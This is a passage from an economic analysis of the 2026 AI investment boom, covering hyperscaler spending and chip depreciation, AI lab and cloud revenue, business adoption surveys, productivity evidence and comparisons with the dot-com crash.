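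The current episode fits the pattern so far. Goldman's basket of AI shares peaked relative to the rest of the market in June 2026, and hyperscaler spending will set another record in the fourth quarter if companies keep to their plans. Two booms and an unfinished third are thin evidence, but spending has good reason to lag behind share prices because companies sign contracts years ahead. Alphabet listed $1.08 trillion of commitments, some stretching past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to its computing suppliers (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*). Its commitments to Amazon and Microsoft apply whether or not it uses the capacity.

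The level of spending is therefore a late signal for anyone trading AI shares. Growth in spending turns earlier, with Goldman forecasting a peak in growth only about a quarter after the June high in AI shares. Guidance turns earlier still, because it covers money companies have yet to spend.

Capital spending guidance changes later than share prices, but this is less of a drawback for judging recession risk. The guidance only has to come before suppliers lose orders and cut jobs, and it usually should.

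### Burry and the life of a chip

A company's annual depreciation depends on how long it expects its chips to last. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of overstating their chips' useful lives. He argued that Nvidia's product cycle was two to three years, while its customers wrote chips off over five or six. He estimated that the hyperscalers would therefore understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares, so he stood to gain if they fell.

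Suppose a cloud company buys $60 billion of chips that bring in $30 billion a year after running costs. Its annual profit is $20 billion if it depreciates the chips over six years, at $10 billion a year, but $10 billion if it depreciates them over three, at $20 billion a year. If the company assumes six years and the chips are worthless after three, it has reported $60 billion of profit when it made $30 billion, and it has to write off the $30 billion difference.

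Nvidia answered that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years based on experience, and that chips it released in 2020 were still heavily used and profitable. Lee and Thompson found this fairly persuasive. When they wrote, the A100, a 2020 chip that helped train GPT-4, was about five years old, and the main cloud companies were still renting it out. This is compatible with Azhar's estimate that a chip stays good enough to train the best models for perhaps three years, because older chips can do less demanding work.

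Hyperscalers have revised their estimates of server life in opposite directions. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

The evidence so far favours the companies, but it comes from a period of shortage, when customers will rent almost any chip. Lee and Thompson point out that weaker demand could create a glut and cause companies to retire older chips early. Burry could then turn out to be right because of the bust, even if five or six years was a reasonable estimate beforehand.

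Longer chip lives also delay depreciation but have little effect on long-run profits if spending stays constant. In the third quarter Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment but recorded only $8.4 billion of depreciation on them. If it kept spending at that rate, depreciation would rise towards $51 billion a quarter whether the assets lasted four years or ten (excluding land, which companies don't depreciate). Alphabet's operating income was $40.6 billion, so it needs far more revenue from its data centres before depreciation reaches that level.

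Rising capital spending makes profits across the stock market look stronger than they are, because chipmakers record their sales at once while buyers spread the cost over years. 许 reports Goldman's estimate that hyperscaler spending, net of depreciation, will add about 11 percentage points to growth in the S&P 500's earnings per share in 2026 and 7 points in 2027, then subtract 1 point in 2028. The estimate gives a timeline for the "earnings bubble" Goldman warned about in June.

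Buildings raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Microsoft decided in July to depreciate new offices and data-centre buildings over 25 years instead of 15, which would cut the yearly charge on $30 billion of buildings from $2 billion to $1.2 billion. Depreciation schedules don't affect free cash flow, which includes the full cost when the company pays. That may be why investors reacted so strongly when free cash flow turned negative.

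### When a cut pleases shareholders

In July 2026 Alphabet raised its spending plan for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Its shares fell 7 percent, even though cloud revenue had grown 82 percent and nearly every line of its results beat expectations, according to Capital Brief (2026). A week later Microsoft kept its plan unchanged, and its shares rose 9 percent in after-hours trading. Both companies reported strong results, and the obvious difference between them was spending.

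Alphabet's shares fell about 12 percent on 29 October, their worst day on record. This is weaker evidence because, although the company's free cash flow had worsened, its search growth had also slowed to 12 percent, below the 15 percent analysts expected.

Investors have rewarded a cut in capital spending before. In February 2023 Meta lowered its planned spending for the year by roughly $4 billion, and its shares rose more than 20 percent the next day, helped by a large share buyback announced at the same time.

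Suppose a hyperscaler cancels $50 billion of data centres that would have been worth only $35 billion to it. Its shareholders gain $15 billion. Its suppliers lose $50 billion of sales, and if $20 billion of that would have been profit, their shareholders lose $20 billion. Across all the companies, shareholders lose a net $5 billion, so a broad stock index might hardly move. But the suppliers have $50 billion less work, and some of their employees will lose their jobs.

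If investors reward the first company to cut capital spending, its rivals have a reason to follow. But fear of losing customers gives them a reason to keep spending. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that "the opportunity remains extraordinary" and predicted that cloud sales would grow 40 percent in each of the next two years. A company that expects such growth will be reluctant to cut back and let competitors take the customers.

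Some economists would welcome slower spending. The market strategist Ed Yardeni thinks scarcer capital would make companies choose projects more carefully and help the boom last. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, expects a slower buildout to ease inflation and take some pressure off long-term interest rates. But it expects those benefits to grow through the end of the decade, while suppliers could lose orders within months.

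## Consumer and business demand for AI

The hyperscalers' spending pays off only if customers eventually buy what the new data centres produce. In autumn 2026 most measures of demand for AI were still rising, with OpenAI's revenue the main exception.

### Four measures of demand

Reports about AI demand often mix up four things: how many people use AI, how many firms use it, how much they pay, and how much computing they consume. An imaginary accounting firm with 50 employees shows how widely these measures can diverge.

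| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees using AI | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Does the firm use AI? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly bill | $0 | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Computing used (year 1 = 1) | 1 | 5 | 60 |

In a hypothetical firm, a few employees use free chatbots in year 1. In year 2 the firm buys 40 subscriptions at $25 a month. In year 3 it replaces the subscriptions with AI agents that run on a cheaper model and check every client's records. A survey of AI adoption among firms would show no change over the three years, although computing use would have grown sixtyfold and the AI lab's income would have risen and then fallen.

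Customer spending is the best measure of demand for judging a bubble, because only customers' payments can provide returns to shareholders and repay lenders. Computing use matters more for recession risk in the short run, because companies order chips when they run out of capacity, whether or not the work is profitable.

### OpenAI stalled and Anthropic grew

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below its target, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The stall was abrupt, because revenue had grown 50 percent between the second and third quarters (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

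Anthropic kept growing for at least the first of those two months.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI, annualised | Anthropic, annualised |
|---|---|---|
| End of July | No figure | Over $65bn |
| End of September | About $50bn | About $71bn |
| End of October | No figure | About $81bn |
| End of November | About $50bn | No figure |

The July figure comes from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). In *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, Ehsan (2026) took the October figure from Anthropic's stock-market filing and calculated the September figure.

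If OpenAI was also near $50 billion at the end of October, the two labs' combined revenue rose from $121 billion to $131 billion that month, or about 8 percent. At that pace it would grow about 160 percent in a year, well above the 64 percent that Warren and Gildea think the industry needs. Anthropic's $10 billion gain that month was nearly as large as OpenAI's shortfall. Total demand did not stall in October, and some of OpenAI's customers probably moved to Anthropic.

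The case that customers switched to competitors is weaker for consumers, since Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both households and businesses spent less with OpenAI in October and November than the company expected. Some consumers may have moved to Google, whose new Neon model was gaining users by late November. Others may have found a free chatbot good enough. OpenAI can still earn money from them through advertising, which it told Forlini was "scaling rapidly".

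Annualised revenue exaggerates the effect of a good month. According to Ehsan, Anthropic calculates it by multiplying usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13 and adding a month's subscription fees multiplied by 12. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue under standard accounting rules was $17.0 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year. The annualised figure at the end of that quarter was about 5 percent higher, roughly what growth of 4 or 5 percent a month would produce. OpenAI publishes no accounts that would allow the same check.

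### Cloud sales before the stall

The big cloud divisions sell computing to AI labs and thousands of other businesses. Haranas (2026) compared their results for July to September 2026 in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*. The margins below are operating income divided by revenue.

| Division | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $46.0bn | 39% | 39% |
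| Microsoft Azure | $33.2bn | 48% | Not published |
| Google Cloud | $30.7bn | 103% | 36% |

Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 percent more than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group figures (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). The second-quarter total was $143 billion (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2026 Face-Off*). Yearly growth had sped up for 12 quarters in a row.

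These figures stop at the end of September, just before OpenAI's revenue stalled. They can also fail to show a fall in demand when capacity is short. D'Innocenzio reported that Amazon's Andy Jassy told investors in October, speaking of computing capacity, that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast as Amazon could install it. If customers want 130 units of computing and Amazon has 100, demand could fall to 105 and Amazon would still sell 100. Its revenue would not show that unmet demand had shrunk from 30 units to 5.

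### What the adoption surveys count

The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey of AI use by firms. It samples about 1.2 million businesses in six groups of roughly 200,000 and contacts one group every two weeks, so each business answers every 12 weeks (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). The AI question covers the previous two weeks, and the bureau has changed its wording twice.

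| Period | What the bureau asked about | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to autumn 2025 | AI used "in producing goods or services" | 3.7%, rising to about 10% |
| November 2025 to early October 2026 | AI used "in any of its business functions" | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% |
| Since mid-October 2026 | The same, with AI renamed "Super Intelligence or SI" | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

The early figures come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), the later ones from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, and the wording from Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The new question caused most of the jump in November 2025. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argues that the old question missed companies using AI in finance, sales or customer service. The old question also confused software firms, which don't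 produce goods in the usual sense. The latest change, which followed an executive order on the government's terminology, seems to have had little effect on the answers so far.

The survey has already produced one false alarm. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart showing that AI use at companies with at least 250 employees fell from about 14 percent to 12 percent over the summer. Under the broader wording, about 30 percent of those companies reported using AI by early 2026, and about 41 percent by October. Small changes between surveys mean little, partly because a different group of businesses answers each time.

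Firms' plans have predicted their later AI use fairly well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26 and 22 percent expected to be using it within six months. By July, just under 22 percent were. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to use AI in surveys up to May, and the actual share was above 23 percent by autumn.

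The 18 percent figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the share to 32 percent in the same working paper. Other surveys find much higher use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of their firms used AI. But the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average.

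### Use without payment

None of these surveys measures what customers would pay. Between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, the Census Bureau's estimate of the share of firms using AI rose by less than half. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold, and the number of its customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. Most of the added revenue must have come from firms that already used AI and either began using much more of it or switched to Anthropic. Spending could also fall without lowering the Census figure, which would stay the same if every one of those firms halved its AI bill.

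People may also value AI highly without paying for it. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American users of generative AI would want $98 on average to give it up for a month. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but even half that amount would be more than twice the price of a typical $20 monthly subscription. AI labs can't charge for most of this value while a competitor offers a similar chatbot for free.

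The survey by Yotzov and colleagues comes closest to measuring willingness to pay, because it also asked executives about results. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years, though on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Companies can pay for a promising technology for several years before it shows results, but finance departments eventually question the expense. AI revenue would be at risk if the expected gains never came, even with every employee using the tools daily.

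### How much revenue an investment needs

The revenue that a data centre needs depends on its cost I, its useful life of n years, the yearly return r that investors require, and the margin m. The margin here is the share of revenue left after electricity, staff and other running costs, but before depreciation. If revenue is the same every year, the owner needs:

Yearly revenue = (I / m) × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

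The table applies the formula to $100 billion of chips.

| Chip life | Margin | Required return | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 60% | 10% | $44bn |
| 3 years | 60% | 10% | $67bn |
| 5 years | 40% | 10% | $66bn |
| 5 years | 60% | 15% | $50bn |

A 60 percent margin is plausible for a strong cloud company, since AWS keeps 39 percent of its revenue even after depreciation. Chip life makes a large difference, so Michael Burry's complaint about depreciation matters beyond accounting.

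If falling prices cut the cash the chips earn by 20 percent a year, the owner in the first row needs about $63 billion of revenue in the first year instead of $44 billion, because later years will bring in less.

The same method gives a rough test of the whole boom. It assumes that 60 percent of the hyperscalers' investment goes into equipment that lasts five years and 40 percent into buildings and power supplies that last twenty, with a 60 percent margin and a 10 percent return. Their $404 billion of capital spending in 2025 then requires about $138 billion of extra revenue a year. The annualised revenue of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud rose by $157 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026. On these assumptions, demand has kept up with the investment made in 2025.

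The $790 billion expected for 2026 requires another $270 billion a year, or $380 billion if the chips last only three years. If all three cloud divisions kept growing at their latest rates for another year, they would add about $263 billion, so even a mild slowdown could leave them short. This comparison leaves out the money Meta and Google earn by using many of their data centres for advertising and search, but it includes cloud growth that comes from AI labs spending their investors' money.

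Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects $451.6 billion of that to fall due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That averages a little over $100 billion a year. To keep computing at or below 60 percent of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue to average roughly $180 billion a year, more than double its October run rate of $81 billion.

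### Cheaper models

Competition can reduce AI revenue even when customers use AI more. If a company pays $1 for each of 100 tasks and then moves 60 of them to a model that costs 10 cents a task, its bill falls from $100 to $46. It would have to run more than twice as many tasks in the same mix to bring its spending back to $100.

Price cuts have so far been a small drag on revenue at Anthropic, which has published a rare figure for their effect. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Without the cuts, the same usage would have brought in about 3.5 percent more, though some of that usage might not have happened at the old prices.

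Open models could become a bigger problem for AI companies. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in early December. Any cloud company can run a model whose developer has published it openly, so competition tends to push the price towards the cost of computing. That hurts the labs most, while chipmakers might gain if cheap models led customers to use much more computing in total.

### Chip rental rates

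A data-centre owner with idle chips will usually cut the rent before turning them off. Suppose a chip, with its share of the server and network, costs $40,000 to buy and $4,000 a year to run, and is rented out for 80 percent of the year.

| Rent per hour | Yearly rent | Left after running costs | Years to recover $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $17,520 | $13,520 | 3.0 |
| $1.50 | $10,512 | $6,512 | 6.1 |

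A 40 percent fall in rent halves the cash left after running costs, and the chip may wear out or become obsolete before the owner recovers its price. But the owner is still better off renting it out as long as the rent exceeds the running costs of 57 cents an hour. In a glut, rents can therefore fall a long way before owners take chips out of service.

Rents on older AI chips normally fall as better ones arrive, even when demand is growing, so a fall in rents doesn't always mean a glut. In October 2024, Eugene Cheah wrote in his essay *$2 H100s* that the bubble in AI chips had burst, citing a drop in the hourly rent for Nvidia's H100 from about $8 to about $2. Chip supply had caught up after a shortage and newer chips were on the way, but demand for computing kept growing and the hyperscalers went on to spend far more.

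The price difference between short and long contracts is more informative. In a shortage, customers who need computing immediately pay extra. In a glut, owners sell spare hours cheaply, and customers with long contracts end up overpaying. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought about $5 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter. According to Nolan, the company said this computing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals and blamed it for much of the quarter's operating loss. Anthropic is only one buyer, but a company that spends billions on computing would know if cheap capacity were easy to find.

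### Sales between AI companies

Adding up AI companies' revenue overstates what outside customers pay. Suppose businesses pay an AI lab $100 million and investors give it $40 million. The lab spends all $140 million on cloud computing, and the cloud company spends $80 million of that renting chips from a neocloud. Together, the three companies report $320 million in revenue.

If the businesses cut their payments to $80 million and investors make up the difference, the three companies report $300 million in combined revenue. Outside demand has fallen by 20 percent but combined revenue by only 6 percent, and the cloud company and neocloud have lost no revenue.

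OpenAI is close to this situation. Landymore put its operating loss in the latest quarter at $13.5 billion, more than three months of revenue at its annualised rate. Revenue therefore covered less than half of its costs, though some of the loss may be non-cash share-based pay. According to Forlini, OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has $130 billion on its balance sheet. At that rate, it could keep paying its cloud suppliers for almost three years without any growth in sales.

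Circular deals make the figures even harder to interpret. Amazon and Alphabet both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing, but Ehsan points out that Amazon doesn't disclose how much of AWS's revenue comes from Anthropic. Synergy's total for the cloud market may also count some money twice, since its list of suppliers includes Anthropic and CoreWeave, which also buy or resell a lot of computing. The best measure of demand would be cloud sales to everyone except AI companies, plus the labs' sales to outside customers, but no company publishes enough detail to calculate it.

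### Failing demand or ordinary slowing

Revenue growth at the AI labs has to slow, so a lower growth rate is not by itself evidence of trouble. Nolan reported that Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Two more years at 47 percent a quarter would bring its revenue to about $1.5 trillion a year. The table gives a way to tell ordinary slowing from failing demand.

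| Sign | Ordinary slowing | Failing demand |
|---|---|---|
| The labs' combined revenue | Grows by a smaller percentage | Flat or falling for two quarters |
| A shortfall at one lab | Rivals gain about as much | Rivals stall too |
| Price cuts | Extra use makes up for them | Revenue falls although use rises |
| Large customers | Fewer new ones sign up | Existing ones reduce their bills |
| Short-term computing | Costs at least as much as long contracts | Costs less, even for the newest chips |

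The two-quarter minimum is a convention meant to exclude the effects of holidays or a single disappointing model. In early December 2026 the evidence fitted the middle column better, though almost all of the reassuring figures dated from October or earlier. OpenAI's consumer business was the most worrying part.

Anthropic's fourth-quarter results could show growth even if its revenue stopped growing at the end of October. If revenue stayed at October's pace through November and December, the company would report about $20 billion for the quarter, 19 percent more than in the third quarter.

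## Evidence on productivity

Companies will keep paying for AI in the long run only if it helps them produce more. Economists track this with labour productivity, the amount of goods and services workers produce per hour. Fast productivity growth would make the profits investors expect from AI more plausible, but it would not prove that share prices are justified, because the gains may go to AI companies' customers instead of their shareholders.

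### Trials of workers with and without AI

A gradual rollout of AI can show its effect on workers' output almost as well as a randomized trial. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. Beginners gained the most, while the most skilled agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

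Other customer-service studies have similar findings. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which describes a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, cites another study in which AI-generated suggestions sped up replies in online chats and improved customers' mood. But customer service is an easy case because the work is repetitive and the results are easy to count. And a company with a fixed number of complaints saves money only if it employs fewer agents or gives them other useful work.

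Results for programming are less consistent. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers and randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. Models have improved a lot since then, and a follow-up that METR described in February 2026 pointed to a speed-up. METR didn't trust the size of the new estimate, because many programmers had refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Trials of such a fast-changing technology go out of date quickly, and control groups are getting harder to find.

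The benefit also depends on skill in using AI. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. AI raised performance on average, but participants who were bad at questioning the model and checking its answers gained little or did worse. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would benefit. The experiment tested self-study, not paid work, but it suggests that a company can't get the full benefit just by buying subscriptions.

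### Surveys of time saved

Surveys cover more kinds of work than trials, but they rely on people's own estimates. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a 40-hour week, that saving would let them do about 21 percent more work.

The true gain is probably smaller than seven hours. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers found their 637 respondents through online panels, which may contain too many frequent AI users. Most of the researchers also work for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI. Of the scientists who save time, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output. If the seven hours do not already account for this, a scientist who spends a quarter of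 them checking gains just over five.

Faster work on some tasks may also do little for the whole project. About 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments, and 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

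Doubling the speed of half the work makes the project 1.33 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the project would be only twice as fast.

OpenAI's own research on scientists has a similar limitation. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed messages from 1,819 academics and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Nearly all of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But everyone in the sample had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and their messages don't measure how much more they discover with AI.

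*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, compared a survey of 25,000 workers in occupations exposed to AI with official records. Those who used AI reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, but the records showed no measurable change in pay or hours. The data end in 2024, before companies began using AI agents widely.

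### Company accounts

Few companies report the effect of AI separately, so most company accounts can't show whether saved hours turn into profit. Comparing companies that adopt AI with those that don't is also difficult, because early adopters may have been better managed to begin with. Kristina McElheran and colleagues tried to correct for such differences in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), using Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 on tens of thousands of manufacturers. They found that productivity fell at first in firms that adopted AI, though early adopters later grew faster than their competitors. Most of these firms' AI was of older kinds, such as software that inspects products or predicts breakdowns, so the study is only indirect evidence about chatbots and agents.

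Evidence on newer tools was discouraging at the end of 2025. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) cited studies by McKinsey and the MIT Media Lab suggesting that most businesses were not yet getting meaningful returns.

Profits have since risen strongly, but not necessarily because of AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that nonfinancial corporations earned 17.8 percent more profit per unit of output in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while their productivity rose only 3.1 percent. Across the business sector, prices rose 4.7 percent and labour costs per unit rose 1.4 percent, so higher prices probably explain much of the gain. The profit figure also includes chipmakers, whose profits come from the investment boom itself.

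### What the national figures show

American productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Times of Oman, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). Output grew 3.7 percent, while hours worked grew only 0.1 percent. Productivity was up a more ordinary 2.1 percent from a year earlier.

Quarterly growth swings far more than yearly growth. These figures for the business sector, including farms, come from the bureau's September release.

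| Quarter | Annualised growth in the quarter | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | −1.0% | 2.0% |
| Q2 2025 | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| Q3 2025 | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| Q4 2025 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Annualising magnifies small errors. If statisticians overstate one quarter's output by 0.5 percent, the annualised growth rate for that quarter is about 2 points too high and the next quarter's is about 2 points too low.

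Revisions can be large for the same reason. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) first estimated that labor productivity outside farming grew 2.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Less than three weeks later it cut the figure to 1.8 percent, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). In November the bureau raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 percent.

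One strong quarter can be misleading. In January 2026, The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked productivity growth of 4.9 percent to heavy business investment in AI. Growth then slowed to 1.8 percent and 0.8 percent in the next two quarters, even though AI investment kept rising.

Slumps distort the figures too. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 10.6 percent in the second quarter of 2020, during the first lockdowns. As investingLive's *US Q3 prelim nonfarm productivity +4.9% vs +5.6% expected* (2020) explains, employers had sent home many low-paid workers, which changed the make-up of the workforce. Such a change can raise average output per hour without anyone becoming more productive.

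Recent U.S. productivity growth could reflect a recovery from the declines of 2022 rather than an effect of AI. Productivity fell at annual rates of 5.9 and 4.1 percent in the first two quarters of that year, according to Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Revised Slightly Higher in Q3* (2022). Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* calculates that it then grew 2.7 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. That period almost coincides with the AI boom. But if the trend before the declines was 1.5 percent a year, the two bad quarters would have left productivity about 3.3 percent below trend. Catching up by late 2025 would have added about 1.2 points a year to trend growth, which would account for the full 2.7 percent without any contribution from AI.

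Starting the comparison before the pandemic avoids this problem. Since late 2019 productivity has grown 2.2 percent a year, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019 but close to the 2.1 percent average since 1947. AI could account for part of the improvement, though the period began three years before ChatGPT. Furman thinks a small effect is starting to appear "if you squint", but calls the signs debatable.

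Weak hiring may be another reason for the productivity growth. Economists said in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) that slow labour force growth held down hours while spending and output stayed strong. Companies may be getting more from existing staff without AI, at least for a while.

### The productivity J-curve

AI could be useful even if productivity figures are weak. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a major new technology brings benefits only after companies retrain staff, write new software and reorganise work. Statisticians count the hours spent on these changes but miss much of their value. Measured productivity growth therefore understates actual growth at first and overstates it later, producing a J-shaped curve.

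Take a firm with 100 employees that assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI.

| Stage | Employees on the redesign | Yearly output | Measured output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | $10.0m | $100,000 |
| During the redesign | 10 | $9.0m | $90,000 |
| Afterwards | 0 | $11.5m | $115,000 |

Measured productivity falls 10 percent and then jumps 28 percent, although the firm ends up only 15 percent more productive than it was before.

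Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that official figures had missed a great deal of such investment in the computer age. Counting it would have made American total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017. The early losses at manufacturers that adopted AI also fit the theory, but it is hard to test during a boom because a technology that never pays off would produce the same weak figures for the first few years.

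A delay is costly for shareholders even if the theory is right. At a discount rate of 10 percent, delaying all of a company's future profits by five years cuts their present value by 38 percent. A data-centre owner may also have to replace its chips before customers have finished reorganising. AI could therefore deliver the promised gains a decade from now and still be a bad investment at 2026 prices.

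### Who keeps the gain

Even if AI raises productivity quickly, AI companies may not become profitable. Suppose preparing a tax return takes $100 of an accountant's time, and AI cuts that to $60 while using $5 of computing. The saving is $35, and who gets it depends on competition.

| Competition | AI lab | Accountant | Client |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab, many accountants | $35 | $0 | $0 |
| Many labs, one accountant | $0 | $35 | $0 |
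| Many labs, many accountants | $0 | $0 | $35 |

The accountant's hours fall by 40 percent in every row, so a study of productivity would find the same result whether the lab made a large profit or none. EconoFact calls the outcome in the bottom two rows a "profitability bust", in which AI companies shrink and merge while the businesses that use their tools prosper.

If AI follows the pattern of past innovations, most of the gain will go to customers. William Nordhaus of Yale estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations as profits above a normal return. If AI raised American output by 5 percent, or roughly $1.7 trillion a year, that share would be about $37 billion a year. Alphabet's operating income in the third quarter of 2026 alone was larger. Nordhaus's figure is an average over many innovations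 that competitors could copy. AI companies might keep more because few can afford to build leading models, but they would have to keep many times more to justify the rise in their share prices.

Workers have not received much of the recent productivity gain either. Hourly pay rose 1.0 percent after inflation in the year to the third quarter, about half as fast as productivity. Labour's share of output was about 53 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Business owners have done well, but most of their businesses use AI rather than sell it.

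Capital Economics expects productivity to rise while share prices fall. Its economist Vicky Redwood, cited in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (Ma, 2026), thinks AI will add about 1 percent a year to American productivity for several years. But AI companies' revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify their planned spending, and she expects the S&P 500 to end 2027 about 17 percent below its October 2026 peak.

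### Productivity after the dot-com crash

US productivity has surged before while technology shares collapsed. The Nasdaq fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Productivity growth hardly paused during the 2001 recession, then reached roughly 4 percent in both 2002 and 2003, faster than the average for the late 1990s. Many people who correctly predicted that the internet would make the economy more efficient still lost most of their money.

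The crash may have contributed to the surge. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University argued in *Exploding Productivity Growth* (2003) that falling profits had driven companies to cut costs and jobs unusually hard. He also thought that companies were benefiting late from the money they had spent on computers and reorganisation in the 1990s, as the J-curve predicts. Investors could not have foreseen the crash from the productivity figures, which were strong before it and even stronger afterwards.

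### A lagging sign

National productivity is a lagging sign of a deflating bubble. The first estimate for the last quarter of 2026 will arrive in early 2027, months after AI shares began to fall, and a single quarter is weak evidence. If yearly growth typically strays 1.3 percentage points from its trend, a lasting improvement of one point would take about seven years to stand out clearly from the noise.

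Investors do not seem to be waiting for it. The bureau published the 3.6 percent figure on 5 November, the day of the sell-off that followed the midterm elections. The Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent, according to the Associated Press's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026).

Trials and surveys provide earlier evidence of what AI can do, and a run of disappointing results could give investors a reason to sell. But most of these studies measure AI's effect on particular tasks rather than what customers will pay for it, so they can't show when a bubble will end either.

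Productivity can rise even in a recession. If output falls 1 percent and employers cut hours by 3 percent, output per hour rises about 2 percent. So when productivity climbs after a fall in AI shares, it helps to check hours and output separately. In the third quarter of 2026 both were still rising, so job cuts did not produce that quarter's gain.

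## Past technology booms and the economies that followed

*Progress and peril*, the opening chapter of the BIS's June 2026 annual report, compares the AI boom with four earlier ones: canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the dot-coms of the late 1990s. According to the chapter, each boom ended with a fall in investment that caused an economy-wide recession.

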